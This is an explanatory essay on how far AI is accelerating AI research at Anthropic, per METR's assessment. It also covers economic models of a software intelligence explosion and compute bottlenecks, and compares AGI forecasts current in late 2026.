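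METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate refers to the increase in the pace of progress, not to the share of research AI does or the share of total progress it produces.

The percentage applies to the extra speed. Call the old pace 1 and the current pace 2, so the extra speed is 1. If AI supplies 0.8 of that, Anthropic would be progressing at a pace of 1.2 without it, and AI makes progress

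2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would otherwise be. On this reading AI is responsible for 40% of current progress. If the current pace is really 1.3 or 3 times the old one and the share stays at 80%, AI's factor is about 1.2 or 2.1.

This helps reconcile METR's result with what Anthropic wrote in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. A factor of 1.7 would fit that description. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded in a separate review that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

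The 80% also applies to October 2026, while the 1.9 is an average over the preceding year. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since. Human researchers could therefore have produced most of the jump to Mythos Preview, as Anthropic said, even if AI accounted for most of the extra speed six months later.

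For now, AI mostly speeds up research by helping people do it. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous work by AI contributed much less, although METR saw signs that it would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is "hard to say exactly how much". OpenAI, which METR did not assess in this way, has set March 2028 as its date for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning.

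### Why compute still mattered

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Compute could still be important, because compute that grows at a steady rate keeps adding to progress without making it accelerate.

Suppose that before October 2025 compute and methods each supplied half of Anthropic's progress, in line with the roughly even split that fits the evidence on recent frontier models. Progress then speeds up to 1.9 times its old pace while compute grows as before:

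| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress from compute | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Progress from methods | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | **1.9** |

Compute's share falls from 50% to 26%, but its contribution is as large as ever. If compute had stopped growing in October 2025, the pace would have been 1.4 at most.

It would probably have been lower than that, because researchers need compute for experiments and some methods help more at large scale. The AI that assists the researchers also runs on chips, so any speed-up due to AI is also due to inference compute. METR's finding does not rule out faster growth in the compute that Anthropic uses to run its assistants.

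Companies with more chips can use far more of this help. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, loosely estimates that AI companies run their own models with 10,000 times the compute available to ordinary users. An outside group with the same model but few chips could not reproduce Anthropic's acceleration.

The table also shows how much faster methods would have had to improve to account for METR's result. If compute and methods had contributed equally to earlier progress, methods would have had to deliver 2.8 times as much progress a year as before. If compute had instead supplied 80% of earlier progress, the low end of Mertens and colleagues' estimate for frontier models, the contribution from methods would have had to rise from 0.2 to 1.1, a factor of 5.5. If that increase is implausible, either compute's earlier share was smaller than 80% or Anthropic's progress accelerated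 less than AECI suggests.

### The weaknesses METR admits

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

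As a result, outsiders can examine the argument from AECI but not the evidence that most persuaded METR. METR's judgment is more credible than a company's own announcement because it takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Outsiders still can't reproduce that judgment, and METR acknowledges that its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to fit the evidence together.

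AECI also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and scores on such tasks can exaggerate how useful a model is. In a March 2026 study included in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Even if models are improving twice as fast at passing tests, they may not be improving that fast at work an experienced colleague would accept.

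The comparison period may also exaggerate the speedup. METR saw reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 30% higher than the measured one, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5 (1.9 / 1.3). A comparison with the whole industry would avoid this problem, but no one has comparable internal data from several companies.

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's assessment, also lists three reasons the assessment could be too low: some growth rates had risen again very recently, AECI had at times understated the models' effect on real work, and further automation of research could speed up progress.

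METR also saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, whether in methods, data or compute for training and experiments. It had little confidence in this, since its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

### Are Anthropic's researchers twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures when asked about themselves. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, those who used its best internal model in October 2026 put themselves at about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express gives this as the average, while Infobae gives it as the maximum. Earlier models had produced lower figures:

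| Model in use | Self-reported productivity, as a multiple of working without AI |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 (median), over 3 (mean) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6 |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | 12 |

The polls differed too much for the table to show a reliable trend. The Opus 4.5 figures come from heavy users, according to a discussion started by the forum user wunan, and only 16 people answered about Opus 4.6. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the company had framed its survey. METR also considered the October polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers.

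There is good reason to distrust such answers. In the first half of 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers (the abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). The programmers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects they had known for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

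Taking 20% less time means working 1.25 times as fast, and taking 19% longer means working 0.84 times as fast, so the programmers had overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their 12-fold figure would shrink to 8-fold. The trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, but an error of that size cannot account for all of a 12-fold claim.

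The slowdown itself is a poor guide to 2026, because the models were much weaker then and the participants knew their software unusually well, which left less for AI to add. By February 2026, METR (2026) was using newer data to assess how AI speeds up software developers.

A survey METR (2026) published in May suggests another reason for the high numbers. METR asked separately how much faster AI made people work and how much more value they produced. Respondents reported working about three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People with a fast assistant take on tasks that were not worth doing before, such as an extra chart or a small tool, and finishing these in a tenth of the time adds little value. METR warns that people find such questions hard to answer accurately, so even the lower range may be too high.

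### From faster workers to faster progress

Anthropic's code output is a more objective measure than a poll. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who led the original time-horizon study, argues that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

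A standard economic model shows how such an argument can work. Let a researcher's output be

output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

where s is the importance of code in the job. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises 8^s-fold. That is a factor of 2 if s is one third and 2.8 if it is one half. But if the AI's code is twice as long as it needs to be, the useful amount has only quadrupled, and the factors fall to 1.6 and 2. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

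AI can also speed up researchers' work much more than it speeds up their company's progress. A project might take ten days, with six spent on work and four spent waiting for an experiment to run. If AI makes the work 12 times as fast, the six days become half a day, but the experiment still takes four. The project finishes in 4.5 days, only about 2.2 times as fast as before. Some of the faster work may also go into ideas that turn out not to help.

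The main disagreement is therefore over how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress. When staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take a gain about ten times as large, or 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this estimate is far too high. It offers a guess that researchers working five times faster would be enough, and says the AI Futures Project's model appears to require about eight times. The post also expresses doubt that the true gain from Mythos was close to fourfold.

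METR's assessment fits better with the lower estimates of the productivity gain needed to speed up progress. If Anthropic's estimate were right, even a real 12-fold gain would fall well short of doubling progress, and AI could hardly account for most of the acceleration. By Redwood's estimate, AI needs less than a fivefold productivity gain to speed up progress 1.7-fold, so METR could be right even if Anthropic's staff overstated their productivity by a factor of two or three.

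## Whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating

Todd and Erdil both expected growth in compute to slow around 2030. In forecasts with long timelines, AI progress then slows too, and AGI has to wait for some later advance. In many forecasts with short timelines, AI is by then doing much of the research itself, and better methods make up for the slower growth in compute. The *AI 2027* forecast depends on this. The gap between the two kinds of forecast therefore depends largely on whether AI can keep improving AI without more hardware.

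The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even if neither compute nor the number of human researchers grows. "Software" covers training methods, data and code. The idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965, according to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration from an explosion in the strict mathematical sense, in which capabilities become infinite at a finite date. The first sense is the relevant one for forecasts because real capabilities cannot become infinite.

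METR's finding that AI makes Anthropic's progress perhaps 1.7 times as fast does not show whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, and a one-time boost from good assistants can fade as the remaining problems get harder.

### More researchers against harder ideas

Economists often describe research with an equation like this one:

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

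A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is research effort and c is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = c × E^λ / A^β

With a fixed staff, growth slows as A rises, because researchers have already used the easiest ideas.

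Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and it increases over time only if λ is larger than β, or

r = λ / β > 1

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) argue that such an explosion is possible. Their argument centers on the returns to research effort, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When this ratio is above 1, each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires.

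Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. With returns of 1.2, each doubling needs 2^(1/1.2) ≈ 1.78 times as much research as the one before. The AI workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 1.78 / 2 = 0.89 times as long as the last. With returns of 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long.

| Time needed | Returns of 1.2 | Returns of 0.7 |
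|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.3 months | 8.1 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.8 months | 20 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.1 months | 87 months |
| **All ten (about 1,000-fold)** | **3.1 years** | **27 years** |

At a steady pace, ten doublings would take five years. If r stayed at 1.2, the doubling times would add up to 55 months, after which A would be infinite. But r must fall below 1 before then, because efficiency has physical limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that these limits are far away. It estimates very roughly that language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people, which leaves about 17 doublings before they match the human brain. It expects that software could eventually go well beyond that.

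Returns below 1 would not make automated research useless. Replacing a few thousand human researchers with a much larger AI workforce would bring a large jump in speed at the start, and only afterwards would progress slow down. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate the size of that workforce. (Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.) OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and in one set of research tasks models used about 500,000 tokens in the equivalent of a researcher's working day:

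10¹³ / 500,000 = 20 million researchers

The estimate has a stated margin of error of a factor of ten in either direction. It assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its inference compute for research instead of serving customers.

Full automation, the starting point for Eth and Davidson, is still some way off. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

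### Estimates of the returns

To estimate r, researchers compare past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate r at about 1.9 for language models (90% range 1.1 to 3.2) and about 1.3 for computer vision (range 0.7 to 2.1). An earlier study of computer chess found 0.83. Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1.

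Ho and Whitfill measured research effort crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in each field. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. The true r is lower than the estimate if the number of these uncounted contributors grew faster than the number counted, and higher if it grew more slowly.

Chan and colleagues average the estimates for three fields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. They calculate that each doubling of efficiency would then take 24% less time than the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

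A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although people working in parallel normally duplicate some effort. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends much more on r and on the starting pace. The starting pace of 4.5 months is very uncertain because it comes from Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate.

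The calculation also leaves out training time. Large training runs can last three months or more, so a company making a year's progress every five weeks could not train a new model from scratch for each advance. Chan and colleagues say it could keep improving the same model through later stages of training, or use better methods to shorten the runs, but that it is unclear how much either would help.

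### Would AI researchers have to wait for chips?

The most common objection to a software intelligence explosion, which Erdil and Besiroglu raised, is that AI researchers would run short of compute for experiments. Twenty million of them with the same chips as before could have far more ideas than they could test.

Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can get around a shortage of chips by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the two inputs need each other, and even unlimited researchers can raise the pace only so far. In the usual model, when both inputs start with equal weight, the maximum speed-up is

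2^(σ / (1 − σ))

Unlimited AI researchers would only double the pace of software progress if σ is 0.5, but would raise it 32-fold if σ is 0.83. Davidson uses a similar figure, about 30, in the forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* A 30-fold speed-up would fit a year of software progress into 12 days. A compute bottleneck could therefore rule out an explosion in theory and still allow enough acceleration to bring AGI forward by years.

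### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to try to measure σ at leading AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of staff, average wage, rental price of computing and compute used for research.

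They reasoned from how companies respond to prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If a company can replace researchers' work with compute, it should respond by using much more compute per person. The equation is

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. This gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On that result, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could keep speeding up progress, and an explosion would depend only on r being above 1.

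The second version of the model assumes that experiments must be nearly as large as the models they are meant to improve. It therefore uses the number of large experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute for its largest training runs. The estimate was σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

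The same facts can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves and a company uses eight times as much research compute per person. Measured by compute, the company has responded strongly to the lower price, and σ is ln 8 / ln 2 = 3. But suppose its largest models also need eight times as much compute as before. Each large experiment now costs four times as much, because it uses eight times the compute at half the price. If the company still runs as many of these experiments per person, it hasn't responded to their higher price, and σ measured by large experiments is zero.

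If the second version is right, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, partly because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem either, because although an experiment of a given size needs less compute, the company can also train a larger effective model with the same chips, so its experiments must grow in proportion.

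The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on the split between research and training compute. It gave a ratio of one to three for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They therefore assumed that the number of large experiments each company could run was constant, although the second version is about how that number changes. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain. It stays above 1 in most of their checks but falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently.

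### Replies to the bottleneck objection

One reply to the objection about compute bottlenecks is that the ratio of researchers to compute has already varied by several factors of ten without either becoming a hard limit. If the two could barely replace each other, progress should have stalled. Davidson, who takes this argument from a commenter in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, finds it convincing against the simple version of the objection but less so against the version based on large experiments.

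Another is that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. Scaling laws already let developers predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones. Chan and colleagues think that more research could improve these predictions, and that some advances may need little compute or no experiments at all. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. Researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as the models improved. They could also still easily miss methods whose benefits depend on scale.

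Another reply is that chips will not stay fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which better technology also raises output, and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, fully automated software research and just 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this as long as automation advances quickly enough. This claim differs from that of an explosion through software alone because it relies on progress in other parts of the economy.

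Data could be a bottleneck as well as compute. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Reinforcement learning can make up for this in mathematics and programming, but in a field such as biology, progress may have to wait for laboratory results. That delay may matter less for AI research, where AI agents can test many changes on a computer, than for AGI, which has to be good at other work as well.

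METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), written by two of the economists who worked on the paper of the same name, reviews possible bottlenecks to accelerating progress. These include data, experiments, compute for training and running models, and the possibility that AI becomes good at research without improving much at anything else. It finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Consistent with this, METR later failed to find a clear bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but one might become visible only after AI has taken over much more of the research.

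### Why many copies may not equal one good researcher

The standard model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, a company could make up for any weakness in its AI by running more copies.

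Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, of which AI can do some and only people can do the rest. Software can then improve in two ways:

- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much work AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.

Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and AI can do 80% of the tasks. If efficiency improves without limit but capability doesn't, the AI finishes its share almost instantly and the people concentrate on the remaining 20%. If every task is essential and none can replace another, research becomes at most five times as fast. If tasks can partly replace one another, as in Tadepalli's main estimate, the limit rises to about 60 times.

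If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the company's chips can still do only as much work as 1,000 researchers. AI can do more kinds of tasks, but not more work in total, so total research can never exceed the equivalent of 1,100 people. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, a research force of fixed size makes slower progress over time.

An explosion therefore has to meet two conditions:

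efficiency returns: r_E = λη / β > 1

capability returns: r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

As before, λ measures how much extra research effort adds to progress and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When software quality A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. σ measures how easily more output on one research task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli assumes σ is between 0 and 1, where 0 means every task is essential. A higher σ makes the second condition easier to meet, because the tasks left to people hold back the other tasks less.

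The smaller of the two returns determines whether progress eventually accelerates. Very fast growth in capability cannot make up for efficiency returns of 0.9.

### From the two conditions to numbers

Researchers can't observe η, μ or β directly, but under the model's assumptions both returns equal ratios of growth rates that they can estimate. The rates below are continuous yearly rates, so 0.92 means growth by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year.

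r_E = efficiency growth / growth in research staff = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The staff figure is based on headcounts at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. For efficiency, Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on the fall in the price of running models, because that determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can support.

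Capability is harder to measure because no one has published a full list of research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli works it out from METR's time horizons. If AI can do every task up to a certain length, and we know how research work is divided between short and long tasks, then a longer horizon translates into a larger share of tasks:

r_C = k × s × g / ((1 − σ) × 0.86) = 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

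Here g is the growth rate of the time horizon, equal to one doubling every 131 days, and s is the share of that growth due to software instead of compute. The value of σ, 0.61, is taken from Epoch AI's model of the wider economy. The last symbol, k, describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. Its value of 1.31 means that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people.

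Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different combination of plausible inputs.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| **Both above 1** | | | **49%** |

In 37% of the simulations, AI took over tasks fast enough for an explosion but efficiency grew too slowly. The reverse happened in 7%, and both were too slow in another 7%.

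The 49% is the share of simulations in which an explosion occurs, and it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove only 24% of it. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

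Fairly small choices can change the efficiency result. Using only the price-based estimate of 1.17 would give returns of 1.36. Counting experiment compute as part of research effort raises the growth of effort from 0.86 to 1.15 a year and lowers the returns to 0.80. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown only about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate would give returns above 4.

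The capability result looks more secure but rests on little evidence. The value of k comes from the 15 tasks longer than four hours on which METR had timed people. Including tasks between one and four hours long lowers k to 0.52 and reduces the capability returns to about 1.4, which is still above 1. The model also assumes that horizons measured on METR's tidy tasks apply to real research.

Returns only slightly above 1 would also accelerate progress very slowly. With λ at 1 and r at 1.07, each doubling of efficiency takes only about 4% less time than the last. Progress would need some 50 doublings to become ten times as fast. That is a more than quadrillion-fold improvement in efficiency, which may well be beyond any physical limit. Progress could speed up more quickly for a while as AI takes over new tasks. But for AGI dates, a simulation with returns of 1.07 is much closer to one with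 0.95 than to one with 2, although only those with 1.07 and 2 count as explosions.

### The compute that Tadepalli's model leaves out

The only compute in Tadepalli's model is the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Those researchers never wait for an experiment, and a better method improves the AI without a new training run. The model therefore cannot be used to test the objection Whitfill and Wu studied. If large experiments are essential, progress would stall even if both returns were well above 1. Tadepalli describes experiment compute as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and presents the model as a theory of what AI labour can contribute, not a full account of AI research.

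The model leaves out some things that might make an explosion more likely than its results suggest. In the model, AI never takes over every research task, so it is little help in predicting what would happen in a fully automated laboratory. It also treats an AI much better than any person at choosing what to work on as only more efficient at that task, while the AI Futures Project considers this ability very important.

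### Efficiency gains that needed more compute

All these estimates of returns come from years in which training compute was growing fast. If some of the efficiency gains happened only because of that growth, researchers would not get them with a fixed number of chips, and r would be lower than estimated in a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues accept that this biases existing estimates upwards.

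The size of the effect is easy to work out if one knows what share of past gains, on a log scale, depended on growing compute:

returns at fixed compute = measured returns × (1 − share)

If the share is half, Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns falls from 1.07 to 0.53, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to 0.95. A share of 7% is enough to bring Tadepalli's estimate below 1. Using only the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that did not depend on scale, 0.09 a year, would give efficiency returns of about 0.1.

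That last figure is too pessimistic because it leaves out the Transformer. It also concerns training, while Tadepalli's model depends on the cost of running AI. But reducing that cost can also require more compute. Developers can improve a small model through longer training or distillation, which uses more training compute to save inference compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate that making a model ten times cheaper to run in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute, so a company whose compute had stopped growing could not keep doing this.

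There are also reasons to think r is higher than estimated. Most estimates cover only pretraining, so they miss gains from reinforcement learning and from better software around the model. And while compute was growing fast, it made sense for researchers to look for methods that worked well at the next scale up. With a fixed number of chips, they would look for methods that work better at the current scale, though nobody knows how many of those remain to be found.

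The discount also applies in full only if compute stops growing. If growth slows after 2030, scale-dependent gains will slow too but continue, and automated research would add to them. AI could then make AGI arrive considerably sooner without causing an explosion.

Better evidence would have to come largely from AI companies. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute to run AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now add more than further analysis of existing data. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure directly how far researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

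## Forecasts at the end of 2026 and the record of earlier ones

Forecasters have chosen dates without waiting for those experiments. Forecasts current in early December 2026 range from 2027 to 2050, and the earliest depend heavily on AI already speeding up AI research.

### The current forecasts

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the two milestones that the AI Futures Project forecasts. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi thinks an SAR in 2027 is possible but slightly less likely than not.

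Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, according to Inc. Russia. The same month, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Legg's forecast is for "Minimal AGI", which he has described as an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive work people typically can. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, uses a higher standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in October that he expected AGI within two to three years.

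The best-known sceptics last gave dates for AGI before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so their views may have changed. Marcus and LeCun estimated in late 2025 that AGI was about ten years away. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports the same estimate from Andrej Karpathy, who argued that current AI agent designs were not close to general ability.

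| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR | Probably in 2027 | 10 November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | 10 November 2026 |
| thezvi | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | 25 November 2026 |
| State of AI Report | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | 8 October 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of easier tests | Median September 2027 | Second half of 2026 |
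| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | October 2026 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including the model car | Median November 2030 | Second half of 2026 |
| Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun | AI that can replace a human worker | About 2035 | Late 2025 |
| Andrej Karpathy | AGI | About 2036 | Early 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every office occupation, at limited cost | Median 2047, if before 2100 | 2 June 2026 |
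| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 | 2 June 2026 |

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Some articles still give the group's older dates. Observer (2026), for example, reports 2029 to 2032, which was the group's position early in the year.

Hassabis said in October that he was "updating nearer and nearer", but his dates have hardly moved. His new range falls inside the one he gave in January 2025, which ran from 2028 to early 2030. The Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, have moved their median date for general AI more than two years earlier since the first half of 2026, when it was February 2033.

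### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The two Metaculus questions attract similar crowds of nearly 2,000 people each, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the definition from the effect of who is forecasting. A weakly general system has to pass an easier Turing test, do well at school mathematics and learn an old video game, but doesn't need a robot. Its median date is more than three years earlier than the date for general AI.

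The Metaculus forecasters also expect superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Counted from September 2027, that is January 2030, ten months before their median for general AI. Only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, and medians from separate questions don't strictly add up. Still, the general AI median is probably much later than it would be if that question didn't require AI to be able to assemble a model car.

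A similar oddity appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or above, but their forecasts of when AGI will arrive imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some apparently expect AI to change society as much as agriculture did without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

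Different definitions can't explain the whole gap, though. The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI, which has to beat top experts at virtually everything, at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. LEAP's experts give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, even though their definition only requires beating the 90th percentile on 90% of tasks.

LEAP's conditions on cost, commercial availability and agreement within the panel could make its date later. The panel also answered in spring, before much of the evidence that led other forecasters to change their forecasts. Based on the differences on Metaculus, the definition might account for roughly three of the 22 years between 2028 and 2050, and the survey date for about two. Most of the remaining 17 or so years probably reflects real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

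The allowance for definitions could be too small, since the answers to AI Impacts' questions on tasks and occupations were 56 years apart. A single median also doesn't show how much LEAP's members disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between people and the rest to each person's own uncertainty.

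### How the AI Futures Project dates an automated programmer

The AI Futures Project publishes more of its reasoning than anyone else in the table, so it is easier to see where its forecasts might be wrong. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) focused on the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone than SAR. An Automated Coder is AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to code.

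The group's model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs and then when a company will have that much. The original version estimated the requirement from METR's time horizons, which meant deciding how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. Nobody knows whether the answer is a month, ten years or no finite length. People also still disagree, as they did over *AI 2027*, about whether time horizons will double faster over time.

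In August the authors added two other ways to set the requirement, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift, their favourite, is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the excess over 1:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20:

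5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

From August 2026 that leads to May 2028.

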